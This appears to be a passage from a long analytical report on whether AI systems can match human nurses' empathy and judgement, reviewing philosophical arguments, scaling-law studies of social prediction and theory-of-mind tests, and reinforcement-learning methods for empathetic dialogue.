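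Part of what Smith describes is behaviour, which researchers could measure by planting errors in charts and comparing how many nurses and machines catch. If the machines caught more, Smith could still call what they do reckoning because they wouldn't care about the outcome, but "judgement" would then no longer refer to anything that makes patients safer.

### Empathy that needs emotion or effort

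Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (*In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, 2021) concluded that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", and that computing power can't help with an obstacle of principle. They grant that AI may become very good at cognitive empathy, but they think a patient needs something else from a nurse or doctor. They call this clinical empathy, which means imagining, guided by one's own emotions, what this moment is like for this person.

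Montemayor and colleagues support their claim that AI cannot empathise partly with an observation from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People don't learn that they are sad by noticing that their head is hanging. Likewise, the researchers argue, people don't empathise by matching someone's expression to their own behaviour when sad and inferring that the other person is sad too. Their own feelings respond to the other person's and guide their imagination. According to Montemayor and colleagues, an AI system can only make the inference.

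They then consider a substitute, "empathy*", which would get the same results by prediction. They object that a system without motives or agency isn't paying attention in order to help anyone, so it is right about what matters to a patient only by accident. This seems too strong. A thermostat has no wish to keep anyone warm, but the room isn't warm by accident. If a system picked out what mattered to thousands of different patients, something in it would be tracking what matters, even if it had no motives. A better version of the objection is that someone who wants to help will keep trying when the usual cues are missing, whereas a system that has only learned which replies people like may not. Tests on unusual cases could provide evidence about this.

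Montemayor and colleagues argue that the person giving empathy needs no special inner sensations, and only the person receiving it has to feel something. They add that even a conscious computer would fall short, because it would lack the social and emotional motivation behind human attention. This avoids a long dispute about machine consciousness, but the resulting requirement is odd. If neither conscious feeling in the carer nor equal results for the patient would be enough, what's missing is a biological way of paying attention. They mostly assert, rather than show, that only biology could supply it.

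The psychologist Anat Perry argued in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that people value human empathy because it is demanding and finite. If the nurse spends an hour with the man, her other patients don't get that hour, so he can infer that he matters to her. In *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024), Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, including Perry, point out that a chatbot gives up essentially nothing to reply and would respond with comparable enthusiasm to anyone. Perry has also said that people value our empathy partly because we are "biological beings with finite energy resources", according to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026).

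In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) reply that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is worth something even to a child who doubts it. They cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and were more likely to hug a member of another group. They suggest that the people hugged would hardly think the hug less genuine because of that belief. But a hug takes the hugger's time whatever the hugger believes about empathy, so the example does little to answer Perry's point. They also imagine a personalised system that would treat one user as more important than anybody else. But a company could sell the same devotion to every customer, and then it wouldn't show that any of them had been singled out. Tagesson and Stenseke are more convincing when they say that attitudes to machines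 can change. If the obstacle lies in what recipients believe, it may fade, and it isn't a limit on what machines can do.

### The "AI fallacy"

Richard and Daniel Susskind take the opposite position. They call it the "AI fallacy" to suppose that a system can perform at an expert's level only by copying how experts think. They reached this view through a mistake made in the 1980s, when Richard worked on AI and law. Researchers then would interview an expert and turn the explanation into a program. The Latent Damage System of 1988, for example, used the knowledge of Phillip Capper, the leading expert on a British law of 1986, to tell users whether they had run out of time to sue. The method seemed to imply that nobody could automate a task that experts couldn't explain. Chess champions can't fully explain their intuition, so a computer champion looked impossible. Deep Blue then beat Kasparov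 by searching through enormous numbers of moves, without thinking as he did.

The Susskinds argue that professionals commit this fallacy when they say that a machine could never exercise judgement. They ask instead, "To what problem is judgment the solution?" Their answer is uncertainty. People go to a professional when the facts are unclear or they don't know what to do about them. It is easier to answer whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person, and the Susskinds think that in many cases it obviously can. Their example is a Stanford system that recognised skin cancer as well as leading specialists after learning from 129,450 past cases, more than a dermatologist could expect to see in a lifetime.

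In a talk reported in Legal Futures' *Susskind*, Richard Susskind sees no reason to think machines won't outperform lawyers at recognising and responding to clients' emotions, and says that clients want outcomes, not lawyers. Daniel Susskind, in HR Magazine's *Asking if AI is smarter than us is the wrong approach*, grants that AI isn't conscious but says this "doesn't actually matter".

Pointing out the AI fallacy refutes a popular argument by showing that a machine needn't copy the expert, but it doesn't show that another way of doing the job exists in every case. Deep Blue had another way because the rules of chess determine who has won, which gives a program something to search for. The Stanford system had one because a biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous. Nothing similar can show whether the nurse should have told the man at 2 a.m.

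*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, discusses when expressions of empathy from a machine would help people, and leaves aside whether AI can really be empathic. They had disagreed in the past about whether empathy is a good thing, but they agree that people benefit from feeling understood. In their informal trials of a 2023 version of ChatGPT, its expressions of empathy did not decline over time and were equal for different groups. When they tested whether it would put someone it had expressed sympathy for ahead of others, as Batson's subjects did, it declined and cited norms of fairness. But ChatGPT only had to write, whereas a nurse who leaves a bedside because somebody else is in pain has to act fairly while the first patient is looking at her.

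The same paper lists several dangers, one of which involves judgement. A machine that sympathises with everyone might validate a person's wish to exploit a partner. Inzlicht and colleagues say empathy has to come with moral discernment to do any good, and they leave open whether AI has it.

### What uncertainty leaves out

The Susskinds' account can be tried on the ward. Let *p* be the probability that the man would rather know tonight. Let *h* be the benefit of telling him if he would, and *c* the harm of telling him if he wouldn't, both compared with waiting until nine. On average, telling him is better when

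*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

Suppose the probability *p* that he would welcome the disclosure is 0.7. If an unwelcome disclosure does as much harm as a welcome one does good, the threshold is 0.5 and the nurse should tell him. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 0.75 and she should wait. A system trained on every hospital record in the world might estimate *p* perfectly, but two nurses who accepted its estimate could still disagree about whether to tell him if they weighed the harm and the good differently.

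The Susskinds could answer that *h* and *c* are also uncertain, and that a machine can reduce this uncertainty too. They'd largely be right. How much the man values a night's sleep over knowing is a fact about him, which a machine could learn by asking him or from earlier patients who looked back on the same choice. But suppose his wife has begged the staff to tell him nothing until she arrives. Somebody has to decide how much her wishes count against his. Past cases show what hospitals have usually done, but that may not be what they should have done.

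The law professor Frank Pasquale pressed this objection in *Automating the Professions*, his review of the Susskinds' book for the Los Angeles Review of Books. He thinks they confuse a profession with the delivery of expertise. Professionals also have to handle conflicts between values that no single measure of success can resolve, such as prolonging a patient's life and preserving its quality. He asks, for example, whether an insurer may expect a patient to travel 25 miles to a gastroenterologist, or 50. Car ownership and bus routes can be measured, but no amount of data can determine how far is too far. He also criticises the Susskinds for relying on Moore's law, because much medical data is bad, and people will have to verify and connect it before faster software can use it.

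Pasquale adds that society marks the importance of such decisions by insisting that a human be directly responsible for them. *Why care resists coding* likewise treats answerability as part of care. It accepts AI that supports a clinician who remains answerable, and objects mainly to AI that replaces the clinician in dealing with patients. The nurse could lose her licence for what she says tonight, and in the morning the man can ask her why she said it. Being able to handle uncertainty wouldn't make a machine answerable in this way. But responsibility is a position assigned by laws and institutions, not a skill, so a careless nurse has it while a gifted student may not. More computing power won't give a machine that responsibility, and lacking it doesn't make the machine's choice any worse.

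Blame also makes people careful, which is a practical reason for wanting the decision-maker to have something to lose. A hospital or developer can accept legal liability for a machine, but then the party with a reason to be careful isn't the one making the decision. The Susskinds acknowledge these concerns. They ask whether there are tasks machines ought not to perform even if they can, mention life sentences and turning off life support, and call for public debate.

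Accounting for uncertainty also doesn't cover cases where the question itself is wrong. The formula gives the nurse only two options, to tell or to wait, but the man who asks whether the scan found anything may mostly want to know whether someone will sit with him. Pasquale argues that defining the task is often part of the job. This is a good objection to the skin cancer system, which can't detect that a patient came about something else, but a weaker one to a chatbot, which can reply with a question.

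People who have feelings can also fail to notice what matters. The University of St Andrews notes retell Weizenbaum's story about scientists whose consciences led them to try to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam, but who ended up answering the military's question instead of their own. They didn't think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

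### What a patient could notice

Some claims about empathy are constitutive, meaning they are about what empathy consists of. If empathy consists partly of emotion, a machine without emotion lacks empathy by definition, however well it behaves. This leaves open whether that lack would make any difference to a patient in the machine's care.

Two night nurses could say and do exactly the same things for a patient, though one feels for him and the other feels nothing and learned the part from a good colleague. The patient couldn't tell them apart, but if he later found out, he might reasonably feel cheated. Rubin and colleagues similarly object that a chatbot's words of shared sorrow are untruthful when nobody shares the sorrow. So the constitutive claim that empathy requires feeling can matter morally without predicting how the patient sleeps or whether he accepts treatment.

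People tend to value a reply less once they know that a machine wrote it, but this depends on what they believe. A nurse who only pretends to feel empathy gets full credit, and people would presumably mark down a machine's reply by the same amount whether or not the machine felt anything. Such results can't show that feeling is part of the skill.

Montemayor and colleagues also describe the practical benefits of clinical empathy. They cite studies in which patients reveal more of their history to doctors who seem emotionally attuned to them. Patients don't follow about half of medical recommendations, and a major predictor of whether they trust a doctor enough to follow them is whether the doctor seems genuinely worried. Cancer patients who feel that their doctor is with them when they hear the diagnosis cope better afterwards. By the paper's own account, all these benefits depend on what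 the patient perceives, so both imaginary nurses would produce them.

It is an open question whether a machine could match the clinical benefits of human empathy, though there is evidence that it might be better at getting patients to disclose. Inzlicht and colleagues cite research in which people were often readier to reveal personal information to a virtual agent than to a person, because they worried less about being judged. A man who has told his doctor that he barely drinks might tell a machine the truth. Montemayor and colleagues expect weaker clinical benefits when patients know they are dealing with AI, but they say this hypothesis needs empirical research. They also have an ethical worry that doesn't depend on the results, which is that hospitals short of money will use "empathic" software to justify fewer hours of human care, and that patients will learn to expect less.

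Perry's recent work makes her view easier to test. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she proposes that empathy helps people predict how someone will behave, by changing their estimate of how close that person is to them and how committed that person will be in future. Low-effort or automated empathy does this less well. On this account, the man learns from the nurse's hour at his bedside that she will probably look in again at four, and he can check whether she does.

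But then the patient needs a helper who comes back, and a helper can do that without caring about him. The nurse's shift ends at seven and she may never see him again, while a bedside system could be there when the consultant arrives and every night after that, if the hospital keeps paying for it. Perry's argument is stronger for friendship or marriage, where commitment means giving up other things, which a system that can talk to a million people at once doesn't have to do. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) also argues that whether an AI needs to care depends on how it is used. In mental health therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, it notes, feeling truly cared for is linked to better health, whereas with an AI care assistant, being helped may be enough.

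*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that anyone who rules out empathy in AI because AI can't feel is applying a stricter standard than the mainly cognitive one that health care normally uses.

### What follows for a forecast

If feeling is part of empathy and judgement, growth in computing power is relevant to the forecast only if more computing produces feeling. Some philosophers think the right kind of computation would be enough. But a forecaster who relied on them would still need to say which kind that is and show that larger models are getting closer to it, and counting FLOP does not establish either. There is also no agreed test for feeling in a machine, so nobody could check the forecast when the date came. Montemayor and colleagues would reject the forecast even if the machine were conscious.

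If machines must be accountable for their decisions to match humans, when they do so depends on legislators, courts and hospital boards. These bodies could recognise software as accountable next year or require a human signature forever, however capable the software is.

If performance is enough, whether machines can match human empathy and judgement is an empirical question, and the objections help identify where machines might fail. Researchers can plant errors in charts, based on Smith's argument, or look for situations that people rarely write about, based on Dreyfus's. They can check whether a system notices when a patient has asked the wrong question, and whether patients follow its advice a month later. They can also give nurses the same tests, and because nurses fail them too, it is important to compare their results with the machine's.

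The Susskinds' position gives less support than they suppose to the argument that more computing power will bring machines up to human empathy and judgement. They say that in the 1980s they failed to foresee the growth in processing power. That is a fair explanation for chess, where searching more moves reliably made programs play better, but it doesn't show that more computing power makes a model better at dealing with a frightened patient, which has to be measured separately.

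## What happens to social skills when models get more compute

Researchers can measure how a skill responds to compute by training a series of models that differ only in training compute and giving them all the same test. Ziems, Held and colleagues did this for three kinds of social prediction in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), and they say they were the first. They fit a line from compute to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, and then a curve from loss to the share of questions the model gets right. The first step is much more reliable than the second.

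### From compute to loss

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the word that actually came next, and researchers average this over text the model hasn't seen. If the model gave the right word a probability of 14%, its loss on that word would be about 2, and at 37% it would be about 1.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to such measurements. The simplest kind is a straight line between logarithms:

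log(loss) = a + b × log(compute)

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b*, which is negative, sets the rate of improvement. As an invented example, suppose *a* is 2.1 and *b* is −0.1, with logarithms to base 10. For a model trained with 10¹⁸ operations, log(loss) is 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3, so the loss is about 2.0. With 10¹⁹ operations, log(loss) is 0.2 and the loss is 1.58. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 21%. The first tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by 0.41, while the fourth lowers it by only 0.21 and takes a thousand times as much extra compute.

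Fuller versions of the formula separate the two things compute pays for, which are a bigger model and more training text:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, *D* is the amount of text, and researchers fit the other letters to their measurements. As *N* and *D* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero but *E* stays the same. Text is partly unpredictable (no amount of computation would let a model predict the surname of the next patient on the ward), so the loss can't fall below *E*.

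Researchers can easily miss a scaling law that exists. Before each training run, a developer chooses settings, such as how strongly to adjust the model after each batch of text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no visible trend when they tried four combinations of settings at each scale. When they tried 256, they found an accurate law using models with as few as four million adjustable numbers. So if a skill doesn't seem to improve with compute in small models, badly chosen settings may be the reason.

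The same paper relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, provided they learned from the same data. That makes loss worth measuring even for people who only care about abilities. But the finding can't be used to predict how good a model with a lower loss will be.

### From loss to correct answers

Accuracy often follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls. The model guesses at first, then improves quickly, then levels off. For a test with four options per question, an invented curve might be:

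accuracy (%) = 25 + 70 / (1 + e^(10 × (loss − 1.2)))

Guessing gives 25%, and no model gets above 95%, perhaps because people dispute some of the answers. Combined with the invented scaling law above, this gives:

| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.00 | 25% |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.58 | 26% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.26 | 50% |
| 10²¹ | 1.00 | 87% |
| 10²² | 0.79 | 94% |

The loss falls by the same proportion at every step. But a researcher who stopped at 10¹⁹ would conclude that more compute didn't improve this skill, and one who saw only the middle three rows would expect a perfect score at the next step. Nobody can be sure where such a curve bends or levels off until some models have been trained with that much compute.

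Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced a further problem with multiple-choice tests to the wrong answers. Suppose a test describes the frightened man on the ward and offers four replies, and a model gives the best reply a probability of 40%. If the other three replies have 20% each, the model picks the best one and scores a point. If a single poor reply has the remaining 60%, the model picks that and scores nothing. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probability the model will give each wrong answer, which also changes with more compute.

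Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely test results track compute in five families of models on twelve tests. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability a model gave the correct answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that the answer options added up to 100%, and it fell further when they marked answers simply as right or wrong. The other tests showed a similar pattern, including Social IQa, which covers everyday social situations. Averaging over many questions doesn't correct for this weaker link with compute. The problem may be worse for social tests than for science tests, because the wrong answers on social tests are often things a decent person might say.

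In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Accuracy on the others was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly. They classed the sudden jumps as irregular because nobody can predict them from the flat part of the curve, so the share of tasks that improved in some way is probably higher than 39%.

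Details of the set-up also affected the results. Accuracy on a common-sense test changed direction in one group's experiments but improved cleanly in another's, which used a different number of answer options, among other things. They left Social IQa out of their analysis because the software behind some of the original results had the wrong answer key.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about this step, reporting that a simple law links training compute directly to accuracy. Both results can be right, since a law may hold for some tests and set-ups and fail for others. Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to establish predictable scaling for a particular task before relying on it. Predictable improvement on science questions is therefore weak evidence about whether bedside manner will improve.

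### Predicting what people say and do

Ziems and colleagues used three datasets about people. The World Values Survey records opinions around the world, and a model had to predict how answers were distributed in a narrow group, such as older, religious women with little schooling in rural Turkey. Psych-101 contains transcripts of psychology experiments, and the model had to predict each participant's next choice. Many of these experiments are "bandit" games, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Americans' Changing Lives has followed the same people since 1986, and the model had to predict someone's answer in 2019 from earlier answers.

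The 85 models had between 0.2 and 12 billion adjustable numbers, shared a design and learned from the same collection of web text. Training each one took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. In all three areas, the loss fell roughly along a straight line of the kind described above. The fitted lines accounted for 97% of the variation in loss (r²) for behaviour in experiments, 88% for the long-term study and 85% for opinions. The researchers were surprised that the models learned to predict surveys and experiments from web text, without being trained specifically to do so.

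These models were too weak to show how loss relates to accuracy, so the researchers tested 35 larger models from seven families, with up to 70 billion adjustable numbers. The larger models differ in training data and design as well as compute, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of compute. In one bandit game, the best model predicted 72% of choices, and reaching 90% would take an estimated 40 times as much compute.

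A high r² means the results lie close to the line, but the line may still be almost flat. In the long-term study, the best of the larger models, Yi 1.5 34B, got 65% of answers right. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much compute, and that accuracy could then rise by at most seven more points, to 77%, even if the trend continued. By the usual approximation (six operations per adjustable number per word fragment), training Yi took about 7 × 10²³ operations. A thousand times that is slightly more than Grok 4's training run, so developers may already be close to the compute needed for the first five points.

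At least one of the estimates is too optimistic. The best models' predictions of opinions in Myanmar were 0.48 away from the real answers, on a measure where zero is a perfect match. The researchers calculate that this gap would approach zero with 83 times as much compute. But their scaling law only shrinks a loss by a proportion, and with the slope they report, that much compute would cut the gap to about a third of its size, or 0.16. They warn readers to treat such figures as rough magnitudes.

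The larger models also provide evidence on whether general ability extends to social skills. Ziems and colleagues combined each model's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and programming into one score. That score accounted for 60% of the differences in how well models predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The relationship was stronger for places whose cities appeared more often in a sample of the training text. For Canada, accurate predictions were linked much more strongly to common-sense scores than to programming scores. General ability seems to extend to knowing what people think, but mainly for people whom English-language web text covers well, and many patients on a city ward come from places it covers badly.

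The researchers don't expect scale alone to make behaviour more predictable in at least a third of the experiments in Psych-101. In one, a bandit game with related payouts, the loss didn't fall with compute at all. People and models may have used different shortcuts to work out how the payouts were related. In seven other experiments, lower loss was only weakly related to higher accuracy.

One of those seven was about risky choices. For example, many people offered £50 for certain or a coin toss that pays £110 or nothing take the £50, although the toss is worth £55 on average. Larger models got no better at matching this kind of caution. This may be partly because the same person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next, which limits how well any model can predict their choices.

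To test whether the models had lacked relevant training data, the researchers trained seven models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Psych-101 itself. They then looked at five of the experiments where scaling had worked worst. In four of them, including the one on risky choices, the largest models still had no statistically significant advantage over the smallest. The largest models did have a significant advantage in two comparison experiments, so the training had worked. Results on the fifth experiment, in which people differed in how much they valued future rewards, also improved with model size after this training, so the earlier failure was probably due to a lack of suitable data.

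### Predicting a choice and responding well to it

In all these tasks, the right answer is whatever people said or did. The nurse needs some of this skill, for instance to estimate how likely the man is to want the news tonight.

A model that predicts people perfectly also predicts their mistakes. It might predict that most people would tell a stranger who is afraid he has cancer not to worry, and then change the subject. Even if that prediction is correct, it would be a bad way to reply to him. Matching human risk aversion isn't always good judgement either. A doctor who explains an operation needs to know that patients tend to avoid gambles, but she shouldn't necessarily share that tendency when she advises them.

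Researchers also need a right answer to compute the loss for a scaling law, and the nurse's decision doesn't have one. If they used what a thousand nurses did in such cases, they would be measuring how well models predict what nurses do, including the mistakes nurses make when tired.

Training that improves one of these two skills can even weaken the other. Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no post-training, because post-training tends to narrow the range of opinions and behaviour a model reproduces. Post-training can therefore make a chatbot more helpful but worse at representing how differently people think. Influence over people also does not have to grow at the same rate as the ability to predict them. A study they cite found that increasing model size brought steeply diminishing gains in persuasiveness.

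### The false-belief test

Theory of mind is closer to what a nurse does at a bedside, because she often has to work out what a patient believes before she can answer him. The standard test comes from the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who in 1983 told children a story about a boy called Maxi. Maxi's chocolate is in the blue cupboard when he goes out to play, and while he is away, his mother moves it to the green one. The children had to point to where Maxi would look for it. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know about the move. None of the children aged three to four pointed to it, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

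Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 192 versions of this test to 17 models whose developers have published them for anyone to run. The versions come from 12 stories that an earlier team wrote, each in 16 forms. In one story, Ed comes home, puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study. Seana arrives a few minutes later. The researchers then varied what happens next:

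- In the false-belief form, Ed goes to the bathroom and doesn't see Seana move the keys from the hall to the study. He still believes they are in the hall.
- In the true-belief form, Ed watches Seana move them, so he knows they are in the study.

The last sentence, which the model has to complete, also comes in two forms: "Ed thinks the keys are in the" and "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The model's answer is whichever of "hall" and "study" it gives the higher probability. The remaining versions change the order in which the story mentions the two places, so a model can't do well by always repeating the last one mentioned.

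The true-belief stories, in which nobody is mistaken, matter because a model could pass every false-belief story by always naming the place where the object started. That strategy would get every true-belief story wrong. Most people who cite success on false-belief tests as evidence of theory of mind don't mention how the same model did on true-belief stories.

Across the 17 models, each additional billion adjustable numbers raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%. But larger models did better only on false beliefs. On true beliefs they did worse. The effect is easiest to see in OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. The researchers searched that data and found none of the test stories in it. These are the shares of correct answers at the end of text-prediction training, by number of adjustable numbers:

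| Ed's belief and the last sentence | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

Average accuracy over all four rows rises from 52% for the smallest model to 73% for the largest. But when Ed has just watched Seana carry the keys to the study, and the text continues "Ed thinks the keys are in the", the largest model wrongly picks the hall about two times in three, while the smallest does so only a quarter of the time. Adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder than the false-belief ones, of which they get 83% right, but the difference is far smaller than in the models.

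Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute much of this to the word "thinks". Someone who says "Alex knows that Bo went to the shop" accepts that Bo went, while someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the shop" is either unsure or believes Alex is wrong. So in ordinary text, "thinks" often signals that a person's belief differs from the facts. A model that has learned this pattern will favour the place where the keys are not. This helps when Ed is mistaken but hurts when he isn't, and larger models seem to have learned the pattern more strongly. A study the researchers cite found a similar effect in people.

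They tested the explanation by intervening in a post-trained version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. A model represents each sentence it reads as long lists of numbers. The researchers subtracted the lists for the "goes to get" sentences from those for the "thinks" sentences to get a list representing the difference. To avoid giving away answers, they calculated it from eleven stories and tested it on the twelfth. Adding this list while the model read a "goes to get" sentence made it better at false beliefs and worse at true ones, as if the sentence had contained "thinks". Subtracting the list while the model read a "thinks" sentence made it better at true beliefs.

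This is good evidence that the wording drives the answers, at least in one fairly small model. The evidence that the verb itself is responsible is weaker, because "thinks the keys are in" and "goes to get the keys from" differ in more than the verb. The researchers want to try other verbs, such as "believes" and "assumes". They don't conclude that the models lack theory of mind, since a learned habit could be interfering with real reasoning about beliefs.

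Either way, this bias could matter on a ward. If the evening nurse writes in her notes that the man "thinks the scan found something", and he is right, a model might still lean towards treating his belief as a mistake and reassure him.

### More compute for each answer

Inference compute can grow as well as training compute. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested reasoning models, which use more inference compute. The models were GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a version of Claude whose step-by-step thinking could be turned on or off.

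The models answered nearly all the classic false-belief stories correctly, with or without thinking. They also did very well on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings. One of the few they got wrong involves a father who comes into a kitchen where a bag of flour has just exploded and says how clean everything is. With thinking on, Claude's reasoning included the possibility that he was being sarcastic, but its final answer was that he hadn't noticed the flour. With thinking off, it answered that he was being sarcastic and got full marks. One story is too little evidence to show that thinking makes answers worse, but extra reasoning clearly doesn't always lead to a better interpretation.

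Thinking helped more when the researchers altered familiar tests to trip the models up. In one altered story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why. Over 14 such questions, it earned 71% of the marks with thinking on and 50% with thinking off.

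There were two alterations that no model fully solved. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. When Adu comes back, he should see it at once. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and called the story a classic false-belief task. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the room. Claude's label for the story suggests a simpler reason, that it recognised a familiar plot and gave the usual answer.

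The researchers conclude that reasoning helps models find correct answers more consistently but doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding. They cite work on other tasks in which reasoning training only made models better at finding solutions that their base models could already reach with enough attempts. If this also holds for social skills, inference compute can make a model's judgement more dependable only where that judgement is already sometimes good. The evidence is weak, because the tests were small, the researchers couldn't say how large the effect was, and the Claude model tested with thinking off had still had reasoning training.

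De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a larger set of false-belief stories, in which an earlier team varied how much reasoning two OpenAI models did before answering:

| Model and reasoning effort | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
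| o1, medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

Giving o3-mini more inference compute had the same effect as increasing model size in the OLMo 2 family. It became almost perfect at spotting mistaken beliefs but increasingly reported them where there were none, and its average score didn't change. Extra reasoning did help o1 with true beliefs, though it still got half of them wrong. So the trade-off isn't inevitable, and it may depend on how developers train a model to reason. Both models are old by now, and their successors may do much better.

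The same data include questions about what a person at home believes and what the person is trying to do. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised o3-mini's score on beliefs from 72% to 97%, but its score on goals rose only from 38% to 45%. o1's score on goals rose from 57% to 59%. Extra reasoning helped least with questions about goals. A nurse often finds it harder to work out what her patient wants from her than what he believes, which she can usually learn by asking him.

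Kouwenhoven and colleagues got less favourable results for models with reasoning training. Those models did better overall than base models, but they were more sensitive to whether the sentence contained "thinks". However, the researchers measured the probability of the next word directly, so the models could not write out any steps. The result therefore concerns the effects of the training and has little bearing on inference compute.

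### The range of the evidence

The 85 models shared a design and a source of text, so they provide the firmest evidence here that compute itself improves a social skill. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, more compute improved models' predictions of what people would say and choose by a lot in some experiments, but not at all in one. This supports part of the argument from computing power. The comparison of OLMo 2 models isolates the effect of compute less well because it varies model size rather than compute itself.

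The top of that range is about a five-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Long extrapolations of loss have sometimes worked very well, and Ziems and colleagues cite a researcher who predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2% from runs 300 times smaller. But they also cite a comparison of 45 models in which predictions of human behaviour improved steadily among the smaller models and much less among the larger ones. None of the controlled models had been post-trained to hold a conversation, so the experiment couldn't measure how compute affects what a model says to someone who is frightened.

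## What training data and feedback contribute

A model learns how to answer a frightened person largely in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. More compute allows more rounds of this training, but it doesn't make the ratings correct.

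In mathematics and programming, software can rate millions of answers cheaply and reliably by comparing them with known answers or testing the programs. But no software can mark "It's natural to worry at this hour, and the doctor will explain the results at nine" right or wrong. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) call empathetic dialogue "non-verifiable" for this reason in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*. *Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on a companion model, says that people long thought such subjective conversation incompatible with reinforcement learning. Developers now use substitutes for the right answer, and a model gets better at whatever the substitute measures.

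### Ratings and rubrics

One substitute is human preference. Huang and colleagues took real emotional-support conversations, had several models write the next reply, and showed the replies to annotators in pairs. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which reply, and the majority decided, producing 2,800 comparisons. But the annotators were reading replies meant for someone else, and the reply an onlooker prefers may not be the one that would have helped that person.

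It is cheaper to have a second language model grade replies against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Huang and colleagues' system, CARE, writes a new rubric at every turn, because someone who needs reassurance at first may later need practical help. It covers understanding the person's situation ("cognitive"), acknowledging their feelings ("affective") and helping them move forward ("proactive"). Here "affective" describes the text of the reply and doesn't require the model to feel anything. The reward is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1:

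reward = w₁ × cognitive + w₂ × affective + w₃ × proactive

In an invented example, the weights at 2 a.m. are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A reply that mainly offers company scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 on the three criteria, for a reward of 0.71. A reply that explains how to prepare for the consultant scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.39. If the weights after breakfast are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the rewards become 0.43 and 0.67, so the second reply now has the higher reward. Most of the situational judgement is therefore in the weights. CARE learned to set them from labelled support conversations and the annotators' preferences. Scoring with the rubric therefore applies human opinions to many more replies without testing whether those opinions were right.

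### Simulated users

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rater with a simulated user. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a person with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it estimates how that person would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the next message. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100.

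Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 such scenarios. Its score on similar test conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that failed outright fell from 76% to 9%, while its mathematics score dropped by only about a point. Training did not make the model any bigger, so a forecast based only on model size would have missed the whole gain.

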